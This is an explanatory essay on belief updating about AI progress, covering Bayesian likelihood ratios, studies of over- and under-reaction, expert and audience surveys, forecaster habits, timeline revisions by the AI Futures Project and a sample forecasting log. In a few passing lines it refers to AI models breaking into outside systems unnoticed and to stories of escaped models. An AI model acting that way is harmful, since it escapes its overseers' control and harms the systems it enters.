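The results of a national poll can stay steady through a summer of alarming news even when many respondents change their minds too much or too little. The legislator, however, has only his own estimate to revise. He still thinks there is a 20% chance that AI agents will do most of a junior programmer's work within two years, and he has just read that a software company in his district has stopped hiring junior programmers.

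To decide how far to change his mind, he has to estimate how often he would read such a story if the claim were true and how often if it were false. Say he would expect one in 60% of months if it is true and in 50% if it is false. The second figure is high because companies also stop hiring when business is bad. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.5, or 1.2. His odds go from 1:4 to 1.2:4, so his probability should rise from 20% to 23%.

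### One report and its copies

Even a change of three points is worth making, because such changes add up. Ten reports of this strength from ten unconnected companies would take him to 61%, but ten articles about the same company should leave him at 23%, because the other outlets would have repeated the story whether or not the claim about AI was true.

Suppose he counts articles anyway. The company's announcement gets ten articles, and he goes from 20% to 61%. A month later, a modest study that points the other way with equal strength also gets ten, and he drops back to 20%. Both pieces of news were weak, and should have moved him only from 20% to 23% and back.

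Another reader, who probably sees herself as someone who doesn't fall for hype, tells herself each time that one company proves nothing, and forgets the story. Each story should raise her estimate by only a few points, but after ten separate companies she is still at 20% when she should be at 61%.

This second mistake is especially serious with rare events. Piccione and Rubinstein point out in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* that people don't recognise two weak signs of a rare event as strong evidence when they come together. Imagine an official who gives a 1% chance that a certain company's model has been breaking into outside systems unnoticed. A tip with a likelihood ratio of 10 takes her to 9%, so she can reasonably still think the story is probably false. A second such tip, from an independent source, should take her to 50%. But if she assigns 9% to each tip separately and averages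 the two, she stays at 9%.

Repetition can be informative, though. *Influence of Repetition through Limited Recall* (2022) notes that a listener may take a repeated message as a sign that the speaker has learned something new. That inference would be fair if a newspaper returned to the story after talking to the company's staff, but not if it only rewrote the press release.

The 61% may be too high, because months without a story are evidence too. If the legislator expects a story in 60% of months when the claim is true and in 50% when it is false, then a month without one has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. If the ten stories came over 15 months, with no story in the other five, his estimate should be 34%. Months without stories are easy to overlook, because journalists rarely report that a company has hired its usual number of junior programmers.

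### A test for moving too much

Looking back over a year, the legislator probably can't say how much each piece of news should have changed his mind. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test that needs only the probabilities he stated along the way.

They compare how much a person's probability moves with how much their uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in probability, so going from 20% to 50% adds 0.3², or 0.09. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the person's current probability. It is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and is zero when the person is certain. For a rational believer, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The idea is that people should change their minds because they are learning something, and learning makes them surer on average.

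For example, a woman wants to know whether two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads. She starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, she drops to 0%, a movement of 0.0625. If it is heads, she rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. Each case happens half the time, so her average movement is 0.1875, the same as her initial uncertainty.

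The general proof is short. When someone goes from p to q, her movement minus the fall in her uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

A rational believer can't predict which way she will next change her mind. If she expected to be more worried next week, she would already be more worried now. On average, then, q equals p and the right-hand side is zero. It is positive on average for people whose beliefs tend to drift back towards 50%, from above or below.

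Suppose an observer of AI starts at 30% on some claim and goes to 60%, 25%, 55% and back to 30%. Her movement, the sum of the squared changes, is 0.09 + 0.1225 + 0.09 + 0.0625 = 0.365. Her starting uncertainty was 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which is the total movement she should have expected by the time the answer became known. She has already moved more than that, and she is as uncertain as when she began.

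This doesn't prove that she is irrational. The woman with the coins exceeds her expected movement half the time without making any mistake, and in some years strong evidence does arrive on both sides. Augenblick and Rabin give a formula for how much movement is too much to put down to chance. It implies that a rational believer who starts at 30% has at most a 5% chance of exceeding a total of about 2.5. The observer would need nearly seven times as much movement to reach that total. The formula is deliberately cautious, and the true limit is probably a good deal lower, but 0.365 is still far from suspicious.

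It therefore takes many paths to conclude that someone is revising their beliefs wrongly. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin want a total movement of at least 3 before they trust an average, which would take nine paths like the observer's. The paths should also cover different questions. Nine people who read the same headlines about the same claim will tend to change their views together, so they provide much less evidence than nine people who change their views for separate reasons.

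A person can pass the test despite starting from a badly wrong estimate, consistently misunderstanding what the news is about, or ignoring half of it. The test also can't assess a single change from exactly 50%, because the two quantities it compares are always equal there. Nobody can show from a single series of estimates that a person moves too little. Someone who fears an accident by a certain date should lower her estimate very slightly after each quiet week, which looks much like stubbornness from outside.

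The test also works only for yes-or-no claims, not for dates. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his forecast date for artificial general intelligence by three years, but whether that was too much depends partly on how wide a range of dates he thought possible.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who gave about 593,000 probability forecasts for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than they should have, given how much their uncertainty fell. Prices on a large sports betting exchange moved only about 5% too much. Careless or noisy answers would also produce excess movement, but only an implausible amount of noise could explain all of it.

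Moving too much was also a fairly stable trait. Among volunteers who forecast more often than average, those with a lot of excess movement in the first half of a year tended to have a lot in the second half (a correlation of 0.71). These people were forecasting elections and wars, and the organisers encouraged them to keep updating, so the 20% figure may not apply to a reporter's view of AI. But the correlation suggests that some people habitually change their minds more than others, whatever the news.

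Several known biases would produce different results on this test. People who give too little weight to what they already knew revise their views too much and stay too uncertain, which roughly describes whiplash. People with a strong confirmation bias, who interpret new evidence as support for what they already think, revise their views too little and end up too sure.

### Weak news and strong news

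People might make fewer of these mistakes if they judged likelihood ratios well. But in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) found that people tend to infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence.

In the main experiment, a computer chose with equal probability between two decks of cards, one with more diamonds and the other with more spades. Participants knew the exact numbers, saw one card from the chosen deck and estimated how likely it was to have come from each deck. If diamonds make up 60% of the green deck and 40% of the purple deck, a participant who sees a diamond should raise the probability of green from 50% to 60%. Earlier experiments of this kind had almost always used evidence at least that strong. This one gave 500 people evidence of 16 different strengths, some so weak that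 the right answer was 50.5%.

Nearly everyone moved in the right direction, but not by the right amount. When the correct answer was above about 64%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.8, participants moved too little. When it was below about 60%, they clearly moved too much, and they treated the weakest cards as if they were about twice as informative as they were. Augenblick and colleagues fitted a formula to the answers:

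perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76,

where strength is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The table applies this formula to someone who starts at 20%, like the legislator. That is a slight stretch, because participants in the main experiment always started at 50%, but a follow-up with starting points of 25% and 33% found the same pattern.

| True likelihood ratio | Where someone at 20% should go | Where the formula puts her |
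|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 20.8% | 21.5% |
| 1.2 | 23.1% | 24.2% |
| 1.8 | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| 3 | 42.9% | 39.2% |
| 10 | 71.4% | 56.9% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 65.6% |

The error on a single weak report is tiny, but it matters because there are so many weak reports. If she made the same error on ten separate reports with a ratio of 1.2, she would reach 74% instead of the correct 61%. With strong evidence, a single report is enough to leave her 15 points or more short of where she should be.

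Participants could also pay for cards. When the cards were fairly strong, 81% bought fewer than the three worth buying, and when the cards were too weak to repay their cost, most people still bought at least one. Anyone who checks AI headlines six times a day but never opens a technical report may likewise be seeking too much weak evidence and too little strong evidence, although curiosity explains some of the behavior in both cases.

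Nobody forms views on AI by drawing cards, so Augenblick and colleagues also asked 500 basketball fans how likely a team was to win at various points in an imagined game. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets that took the lead late in the fourth, which are strong evidence.

Sports bettors and stock option traders, who have real money at stake, showed a similar pattern. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news about it was weak. In the options market, prices moved about the right amount or too little in the last two weeks before the outcome. By analogy, people are probably most prone to overreact when they use this week's AI news to revise their beliefs about 2050 or 2100.

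Augenblick and colleagues propose that people can usually tell which way a piece of news should move their beliefs but are unsure how strong it is, so they treat it as moderately strong. As a result, weak news seems stronger than it is and strong news seems weaker. Participants made slightly smaller errors in later rounds, after some practice. People who said they followed the news more also made smaller errors, mostly because they overreacted less to weak evidence, which is mildly encouraging for reporters.

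The theory assumes that people know which way news should move their views, but with AI they often don't. If a company delays a model because it failed a safety test, a worried reader may take the delay as proof that the models are dangerous, while a relaxed one may take it as proof that the checks work. The pattern can also fail to hold for other reasons. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* presents a model in which people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence if they neglect one feature of a situation, but not necessarily if they neglect several.

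How far people change their minds also depends on what they are asked to judge. In experiments in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022), participants underreacted to information when inferring a hidden state of affairs, but overreacted to the same information when forecasting what would happen next. After seeing a test result, a reader who behaved like them might revise their view of current AI's capabilities too little and their forecast for next year's models too much. None of these experiments asked people to judge AI, so this is a guess about how the findings carry over.

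### Officials and programme evaluations

Few experiments of this kind have used actual policymakers. One exception is *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2020), which covered 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. It found that mayors and other officials would pay their own money to learn the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs when they learned them. These findings don't show whether the officials changed their beliefs by the right amount.

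*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) measured how far people changed their beliefs about development aid. It did not cover AI. The study surveyed about 400 people, mostly at the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank or at workshops the two banks ran. Around a fifth were policymakers, meaning officials such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were researchers or aid agency staff.

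Each respondent imagined a programme meant to raise school enrolment from 90%, and assigned probabilities to its possible effects. Vivalt and Coville then showed them results from two imaginary studies. They randomly varied whether one of the results was two percentage points better or worse than the respondent had expected, and whether the results came with wide margins of error, narrow ones or none. Respondents then assigned probabilities again. Vivalt and Coville used the two answers to calculate how much weight each person had given the new results, where 0 means ignoring them and 1 means adopting them completely.

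Respondents gave good news more weight than bad news, by about 0.17 on that scale. They also seemed to pay too little attention to margins of error, and so reacted too similarly to precise and imprecise studies. To show what these biases could do together, Vivalt and Coville simulated a typical respondent who reads six new studies. The respondent would expect the programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 points, about 9% more than the 4.1 points a rational reader with the same starting beliefs would expect. He would also be too sure of his estimate, with a 95% range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2, or 31% too narrow.

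The evidence for both biases is weaker than those figures suggest. Only 55% of the calculated weights fell between 0 and 1, as they should, so many respondents were using the scale loosely or reasoning in some other way. When Vivalt and Coville kept only the sensible weights, the effect of good news shrank to less than half its size and could have been due to chance. The neglect of margins of error was statistically significant in only one of three versions of the analysis. The researchers also didn't pay respondents for correct answers, because they worried that this would make officials afraid of being wrong.

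Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in bias between policymakers, aid staff and researchers. But policymakers started out expecting larger effects than researchers did and were surer of them, although they said they knew less about the programmes. Since policymakers handled new evidence about as well as researchers, their optimism probably came mostly from what they had seen and heard before.

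It isn't obvious what counts as good news about AI. An official who hopes AI will cut her department's costs may welcome an impressive test result that frightens her colleague. People's tendency to ignore margins of error should apply to AI more readily, because AI studies are often small. For example, people who ignore the wide interval around METR's estimate that returning developers worked 18% faster with AI will treat it as a finding that AI speeds programmers up.

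Reporting the sample size may be an easy remedy. In a further experiment, Vivalt and Coville found that respondents paid more attention to a study's precision when told how many people were in it than when given the equivalent margin of error. A staffer briefing a legislator on METR's result could therefore leave out the interval and write "18% faster, from a study of ten developers".

### The same experts, nine months apart

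The best direct evidence on how people revise their views of AI comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, because its members answered the same question twice. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. They divided probability among the levels of a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (a technology of the century), agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

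| Group | Average expected level, summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to every expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up by one level. That is a moderate change for nine months in which AI improved quickly. Superforecasters moved about twice as far, which roughly halved their distance from the experts, from 0.36 levels to 0.17. The two groups came closer without any organised debate, whereas four months of written debate in the 2022 tournament had failed to bring them together on a different question, long-term risk. Perhaps superforecasters change their minds more in response to events than to debate with experts, although the comparison is loose.

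The panel's members of the public barely changed their views and ended up slightly further from the experts than before. They may have followed AI less closely, or heard the same news and given it less weight.

These averages include people who moved in opposite directions after the same nine months of news. While 74% of the experts and superforecasters stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% became much more impressed by AI's prospects, rising by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one level. Some of those who moved this far may have had good reasons, and others may have answered a vague question differently the second time. Two answers from each person are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

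The 74% who stayed within one level may still have changed their views. Someone who went from 7.4 to 8.3 would be counted among them, although she had moved from roughly credit cards to something above electricity. The levels people considered most likely changed more visibly. The share of experts who chose level 8 rose from 38% to 53%, and the most common choice among superforecasters went from level 7 to level 8.

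Nobody can yet say whether these changes were the right size, because 2040 is a long way off. But most people changed their estimates a little, and more raised them than lowered them, which is consistent with what one would expect from people learning that AI is progressing faster than they had thought.

### An evening at Harvard

The survey by Kestin and Soares covers a far shorter period. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public lecture at Harvard by Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned and challenged him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

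Of the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match, 61% chose the same range before and after the lecture, and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range because enough people near the middle crossed the boundary between these two wide ranges. A headline saying that one lecture raised the audience's fear from 50% to 70% would therefore be misleading. For a single person, going from 50.5% to 56.9% implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, so on average people treated the lecture as fairly weak evidence.

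| How much people had heard before | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the lecture, newcomers and experts gave similar estimates. Afterwards, the more people already knew, the lower their estimates tended to be. An argument plausibly moves people most the first time they hear it, since those who have heard it before have already taken it into account. The fall among experts is two people out of ten, which could easily be chance. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have better appreciated Kestin's objections, such as the idea that AI trained on human writing may understand human values better.

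People also became more confident, and the newcomers' confidence rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had genuinely updated their beliefs and saw the issue more clearly. That may be so, but newcomers who have just heard one person's case for an hour aren't well placed to know what it leaves out, and feeling surer doesn't make their estimates more accurate.

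Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 moved up. This seems to break the rule that a rational believer can't predict the direction of her next change. Anyone who had read the book's title knew what Soares would argue, and someone who expected such a talk to raise her estimate should have raised it beforehand. But the rule only holds on average over many talks, and perhaps this one was better than people expected. All 89 people heard the same talk, so on this point they amount to a single trial. To find out whether audiences are too easily persuaded, someone would have to measure them at many talks, including some by people who think the danger is small.

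The audience had also chosen to come, and about half of them didn't complete both surveys in a way that allowed matching. Some may have given higher answers because they felt it was expected of them, even though the survey was anonymous. The speaker was one of the two people who ran the survey. Kestin and Soares asked again only that evening, so nobody knows whether the newcomers had drifted back to their old views by April.

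### Who is swinging?

Commentators often describe the public conversation about AI as swinging between optimism and pessimism. The claim that observers of AI suffer from whiplash goes further, because it means that individuals' own views swing back and forth. Testing it would require asking the same people at least three times, since two answers can show a change but not a reversal. The panel and the Harvard survey each had only two rounds.

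The evidence they do offer gives the claim little support. Three-quarters of the panel's experts and superforecasters ended up within one level of where they had started, and most of the Harvard audience didn't change their answer after an hour with a persuasive speaker. Someone on the panel may have changed their view sharply in the autumn and returned to it by spring, but there is no sign that this was common.

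The American polls suggest the same thing, although pollsters questioned different people each time. The averages barely moved between March and late September. A steady average could hide large individual swings if some people became alarmed while others calmed down. But whiplash is supposed to come from headlines, and headlines about a break-in should push most readers in the same direction at once. If those headlines had had a strong, lasting effect, the averages would have jumped. The polls could still have missed swings that lasted only a few days.

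Commentary on AI swung from talk of a stall in August 2025 to stories of escaped models a year later, but such swings can happen without any commentator changing their mind. Suppose one newspaper columnist gives a 60% chance that AI will transform the economy within ten years, another gives 25%, and neither ever changes their estimate. If the editor runs the first after every breakthrough and the second after every disappointment, the paper's forecast will seem to move by 35 percentage points several times a year. A reader who adopts whichever view she read last will change her own estimate just as often.

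So the swings are probably more in commentary than in individual beliefs, though this is a guess based on a few examples. Nobody seems to have tracked the tone of AI coverage from month to month and compared it with repeated answers from the same readers. The 20% excess movement among geopolitical forecasters suggests that individuals also contribute to the swings, because many revise their views somewhat too much even when they are trying to be accurate. That excess is still much smaller than a move from 10% to 60% and back in a month.

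There is hardly any data tracking how individual journalists, policymakers and technologists change their views on AI over time. The survey of local officials questioned different people each year, the national security practitioners answered only once, and the young mathematicians relied on memory. METR's developers answered before and after their work, but only about their own speed. Bregman and Borretti, who wrote about changing their minds, both moved mainly in one direction, but people who have gone back and forth repeatedly may be less keen to publish essays about it.

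Reporters may be the group most at risk, because they have to take in every announcement on the day it appears, when it is hardest to tell how strong the evidence is. But their experience of earlier announcements may also protect them. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by asking a group of reporters, legislative staff and engineers every month for their probabilities on the same 20 yes-or-no questions, all of which will be settled within a year. If the average starting uncertainty were 0.2, each person's expected movement would total about 4 over the year. That is above Augenblick and Rabin's minimum of 3, so the researchers could start to judge people individually.

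## Keeping a record and checking it

A reporter or an engineer can write down a few probabilities each month and score them later. Memory is a poor substitute for a written record, even for specialists. In July 2022, Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, had a median forecast of 2050 for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work. He had moved it to 2038 by January 2024 and to 2035 by the middle of that year. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project's log of his and Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates, Lifland says he can only guess why he made either change.

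### Habits of accurate forecasters

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, used records from a geopolitical forecasting tournament held from 2011 to 2015 to look for habits that go with accuracy. The 515 volunteers worked alone, chose among 481 questions about world affairs and could revise their answers whenever they liked. A typical question stayed open for just under three months. The researchers measured each person's habits on half of the questions and accuracy on the other half, so a lucky run on one set couldn't produce a link between the two.

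| How people changed their forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Small changes, often | 0.15 |
| Large changes, often | 0.19 |
| Small changes, seldom | 0.20 |
| Large changes, seldom | 0.22 |

The tournament scored on a scale from 0 to 2, so the table halves its figures. "Often" means more than 1.6 forecasts per question, which is a low threshold, and "small" means an average change of less than 19 percentage points. After earning the title and joining teams, superforecasters made about five forecasts per question and changed them by 11 points on average.

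Small changes were mostly a sign of a good first estimate, which needed little correction. Atanasov and colleagues tested whether making smaller changes would itself improve accuracy by recalculating everyone's final forecasts as if each change had been smaller or larger. Shrinking the changes by up to 30% made the scores as much as 4% worse, and enlarging them by 20–30% made the scores 0.3% better. People who revised frequently had first estimates no better than others' but finished more accurate. It therefore makes sense to work on the first estimate, review it regularly, and base the size of any change on the evidence.

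An hour of training made forecasts 8–10% more accurate over a season. Each season the organisers picked about half of the participants at random to receive it, so this result, unlike the others, shows cause and effect. The training covered starting from a base rate for similar cases, averaging estimates from several sources and revising when new information arrives. It didn't tell people to make small revisions, but trained participants' revisions were 12% smaller than other people's, which accounted for roughly 29% of the benefit (interval 9% to 55%).

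Simple arithmetic shows why averaging several people's forecasts helps. Suppose a reporter gives an event a 40% chance and her colleague gives it 80%. If it happens, they score 0.36 and 0.04, an average of 0.20, while the midpoint of 60% would have scored 0.16. If it doesn't happen, they average 0.40 and the midpoint scores 0.36. In both cases the midpoint's score is lower, and so better, by 0.04, which is the square of half the gap between their forecasts. The better of the two forecasters may still beat the midpoint, but they can't know in advance who that will be. The gain disappears if the colleague copies her number. Atanasov and colleagues also cite research in which small groups chosen for past accuracy beat larger, less selective ones, so three careful forecasters in a newsroom could be worth having.

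### Slow subjects and fast ones

World politics mostly changes little over three months. Of the tournament questions that asked whether the status quo would change, 77% ended with no change. AI has changed much faster, and superforecasters, who had these habits to an unusual degree, badly underestimated how fast. So perhaps the habits that helped in the tournaments don't work for forecasting AI.

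Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not hold where large shifts are common. They doubt that sudden events would have reversed the pattern, because the tournament included the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis. But their data partly support the warning. Small changes to forecasts were clearly associated with accuracy on questions that had a time limit and ended in no change. On the remaining questions, the association was about a third as strong and could have been due to chance.

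Forecasters can adapt in several ways. The best supported is to start from the trend instead of the present level, since trend formulas matched or beat groups of forecasters both in the 2022 tournament and on ForecastBench. In practice, forecasters would check how much a score rose in each of the last few six-month periods before looking at how high it is now.

Widening one's ranges is harder to justify. On a yes-or-no question, it means moving extreme probabilities towards the middle. Someone who raises all her 5% forecasts to 20% improves her score only if more than 12.5% of those events happen. No experiment appears to have tested whether widening helps on AI questions. Experts' scored forecasts of AI performance were mostly too low, which supports moving the whole range up more than widening it in both directions.

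A forecaster should leave some probability for a break in the trend in either direction, but there is little evidence that anyone can tell which one is coming. In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought that AI progress would more likely than not slow down within a year or two. He had a good reason, which was that companies had been rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and couldn't keep that up for long. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up two months before he wrote.

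### Dates that moved out and back

Few have published their changes of mind about AI in as much detail as the AI Futures Project. Its staff are specialists who build mathematical models of AI progress, so their record can't show how reporters or legislators revise their views. It still deserves some attention because some of them have forecast well. In AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025, three staff members who agreed to be named came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

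*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group has revised its dates four times since that December, counting the new model it published then. The table separates new evidence about the world from changes in the group's own reasoning.

| Revision | Effect on the dates | New evidence | Method and judgement |
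|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Model's date for automated coding 3–5 years later | Time horizons grew more slowly than expected | Corrected errors, new treatment of AI's effect on research |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years sooner | New models, faster growth in time horizons | Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thought necessary |
| August 2026 | Slightly sooner | Estimates of how much AI speeds up coding, company revenue | Two new ways of calculating the date |
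| November 2026 | AI that replaces human AI researchers likely in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic | METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration, several quick extrapolations |

The December change came mostly from revising the model's method. With Lifland's inputs, the central date for a superhuman coder moved back about five years, from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes only about 0.6 years of that to slower growth in time horizons. The largest part, about two years, came from a lower estimate of how much AI will speed up AI research before it can do all the coding. The old model contained a bug and left out the fact that research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Lifland had never fully trusted that model. When it gave December 2028, he set his own median at 2030 to allow for mistakes he hadn't found.

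Newspapers covered the revision badly. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Several papers compared 2027, which had been the single most likely year, with a median from the new model. The most likely year can come well before the median when some of the probability lies decades ahead. Some papers also attributed Lifland's figures to Kokotajlo, whose own median for AI that matches top experts had moved from 2028 to late 2030.

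Evidence accounted for more of the change in April. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites results from three new models and shortens the estimated doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to about four. Kokotajlo also decided that automating coding would require a time horizon of one year instead of three, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That judgement removes 1.6 doublings, which at the new pace accounts for about six of the roughly 18 months by which his date moved. The effect would be smaller if growth accelerates, as the project expects. Lifland's date moved by a similar amount overall without that judgement.

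In August, a revised method gave nearly the same answer as before. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said this made them somewhat more confident, but noted that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed what they already thought.

The November revision was much larger and depended heavily on one document, for which METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), test scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. On that guess, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times the old one. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are, the 1.9 could be between 1.1 and 2.9, and the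 same calculation then gives 1.1 to 2.5. The public version of the document leaves out the evidence for METR's view that computing power for training doesn't explain the change.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded within days in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect that in 2027 AI will probably reach the point where a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Even his version of the model had put the chance of a 1.7-fold effect by November below 4%. Anyone who started at 4% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 24 to reach even odds. Eleven weeks inside a company can produce strong evidence, but a figure that includes a guess of 80% is unlikely to be that strong. However, the group never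 fully trusted its model, so the probability they actually started from was presumably higher.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists several other people who also revised their dates, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, along with many sceptics. Because they were reacting to the same report, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent revisions would be.

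Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but after two weeks he thought "people are updating too quickly". METR's report concerns AI's ability to speed up AI research and offers no evidence that an automated researcher would soon match experts in every other field, where useful data may be slow to collect. This objection leaves the forecast about AI researchers mostly intact but weakens the group's other forecast more, a 35–65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

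Kokotajlo's median for that last milestone moved from 2027 in January 2025 to late 2030 a year later, and by November 2026 it had moved most of the way back. The April change followed a list he had written in December 2025 of what would shorten his dates, including benchmark trends keeping their pace and AI revenue at least quadrupling in 2026. It was therefore less erratic than it may look from outside. The group also grades its own predictions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%.

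The group's December correction to its model reduced AI's role in speeding up AI research. If METR is right, that speedup is now about five months ahead of the original scenario. The group was right to fix its errors, but the fix seems to have moved its forecast away from what happened, because the corrected model relied on guesses as much as the old one had. Outsiders should treat the group's dates as uncertain by several years and copy its habit of publishing its reasons.

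### An hour a month

Nobody has tested a routine like the following on reporters, legislative aides or engineers. It is based on the tournament where possible, and its six reviews, one a month, roughly match the five forecasts that superforecasters made per question.

The first session is for choosing five questions. Each needs a deadline within about six months and a named source that will settle it. Next to each question goes the answer that a base rate or trend alone would give, and only then the person's own probability. After that, an hour on the first Monday of each month is enough:

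- Ten minutes to check whether any question has an answer.
- Thirty minutes to review the five probabilities, writing down the reason for each change and whether it is new evidence or new thinking.
- Twenty minutes to read one source by someone who would expect the opposite.

The last item has only indirect support. In the tournament, people who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking revised their forecasts more often.

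Suppose one of the legislator's aides starts a log on 4 January 2027. All the entries and outcomes in this example are invented. Her first question is whether METR will publish an 80% time horizon of at least 16 hours by 30 June.

| Date | Probability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | 55% | From 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026, this needs a doubling about every six months. Recent doublings took four to seven, but METR can't test every model. |
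| 1 February | 60% | A company reports a big gain on another coding test. It would hardly have published a bad result (ratio 1.2). |
| 1 March | 55% | No new measurement, and a month less to get one (ratio 0.8). |
| 5 April | 75% | METR measures 11 hours for a model from January, and stronger ones are out (ratio 2.5). |
| 3 May | 80% | METR confirms that it is testing two of those (ratio 1.3). |
| 7 June | 80% | METR promises results this month, but a critic argues that it has too few long tasks to measure 16 hours. These roughly cancel. |

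At the end of June she scores her first and last forecasts on all five questions.

| Question | First | Last | Outcome | First score | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR publishes a time horizon of 16 hours or more | 55% | 80% | Yes | 0.203 | 0.040 |
| One of five named companies discloses a new break-in by its model | 60% | 75% | Yes | 0.160 | 0.063 |
| The governor signs the incident reporting bill | 40% | 15% | No | 0.160 | 0.023 |
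| The local software company advertises a junior programming job | 30% | 20% | Yes | 0.490 | 0.640 |
| The next AP poll finds that 70% or more think AI is developing too fast | 25% | 20% | No | 0.063 | 0.040 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.215** | **0.161** |

Her average improved from 0.215 to 0.161, so changing her mind helped overall. The job advertisement forecast accounts for four-fifths of the remaining error. When she looks up why she lowered that forecast from 30% to 20%, she finds two articles about the company's hiring freeze, both based on the same announcement. If she had stayed at 30%, her final average would have been 0.131.

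Five questions are too few for her to conclude much from the score. If her final probabilities were perfectly calibrated, she could expect a score of about 0.16, but luck would typically move a five-question average by about 0.1 in either direction. After 20 similar questions, which would take two years, the typical effect of luck falls to about 0.05. Until then, she will learn more from the column of reasons than from the score.

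A reporter might predict whether announced products will ship on time, and an engineer might predict how many of his ten test tasks the next agent will finish. They can record estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe separately, with a date and a reason, but without scoring them for accuracy.

### Signs of trouble in the log

Sometimes a record shows that every change followed a headline. Suppose the aide's probability of another disclosed break-in had gone from 60% to 85%, then to 55%, then to 80%, each time within a day of a news story. She would probably have cited articles as her reasons, rather than the findings in a company's own report. Waiting for the first Monday prevents some of these swings, because by then she can read the report and see whether the story has held up. If she still can't write down what the new evidence was, she should keep the old number.

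A log whose forecasts never change is harder to judge. In the tournament, people who more often re-entered the same number were slightly less accurate, but a steady forecast is fine when the recorded reasons show that the forecaster considered the news and found it too weak to change the number. Deadlines provide a simple check. If an event has a 30% chance of happening within six months and is equally likely to come at any time, its chance falls to about 6% if it hasn't happened with one month to go. A forecast still at 30% by then suggests that the forecaster hasn't been thinking about the question.

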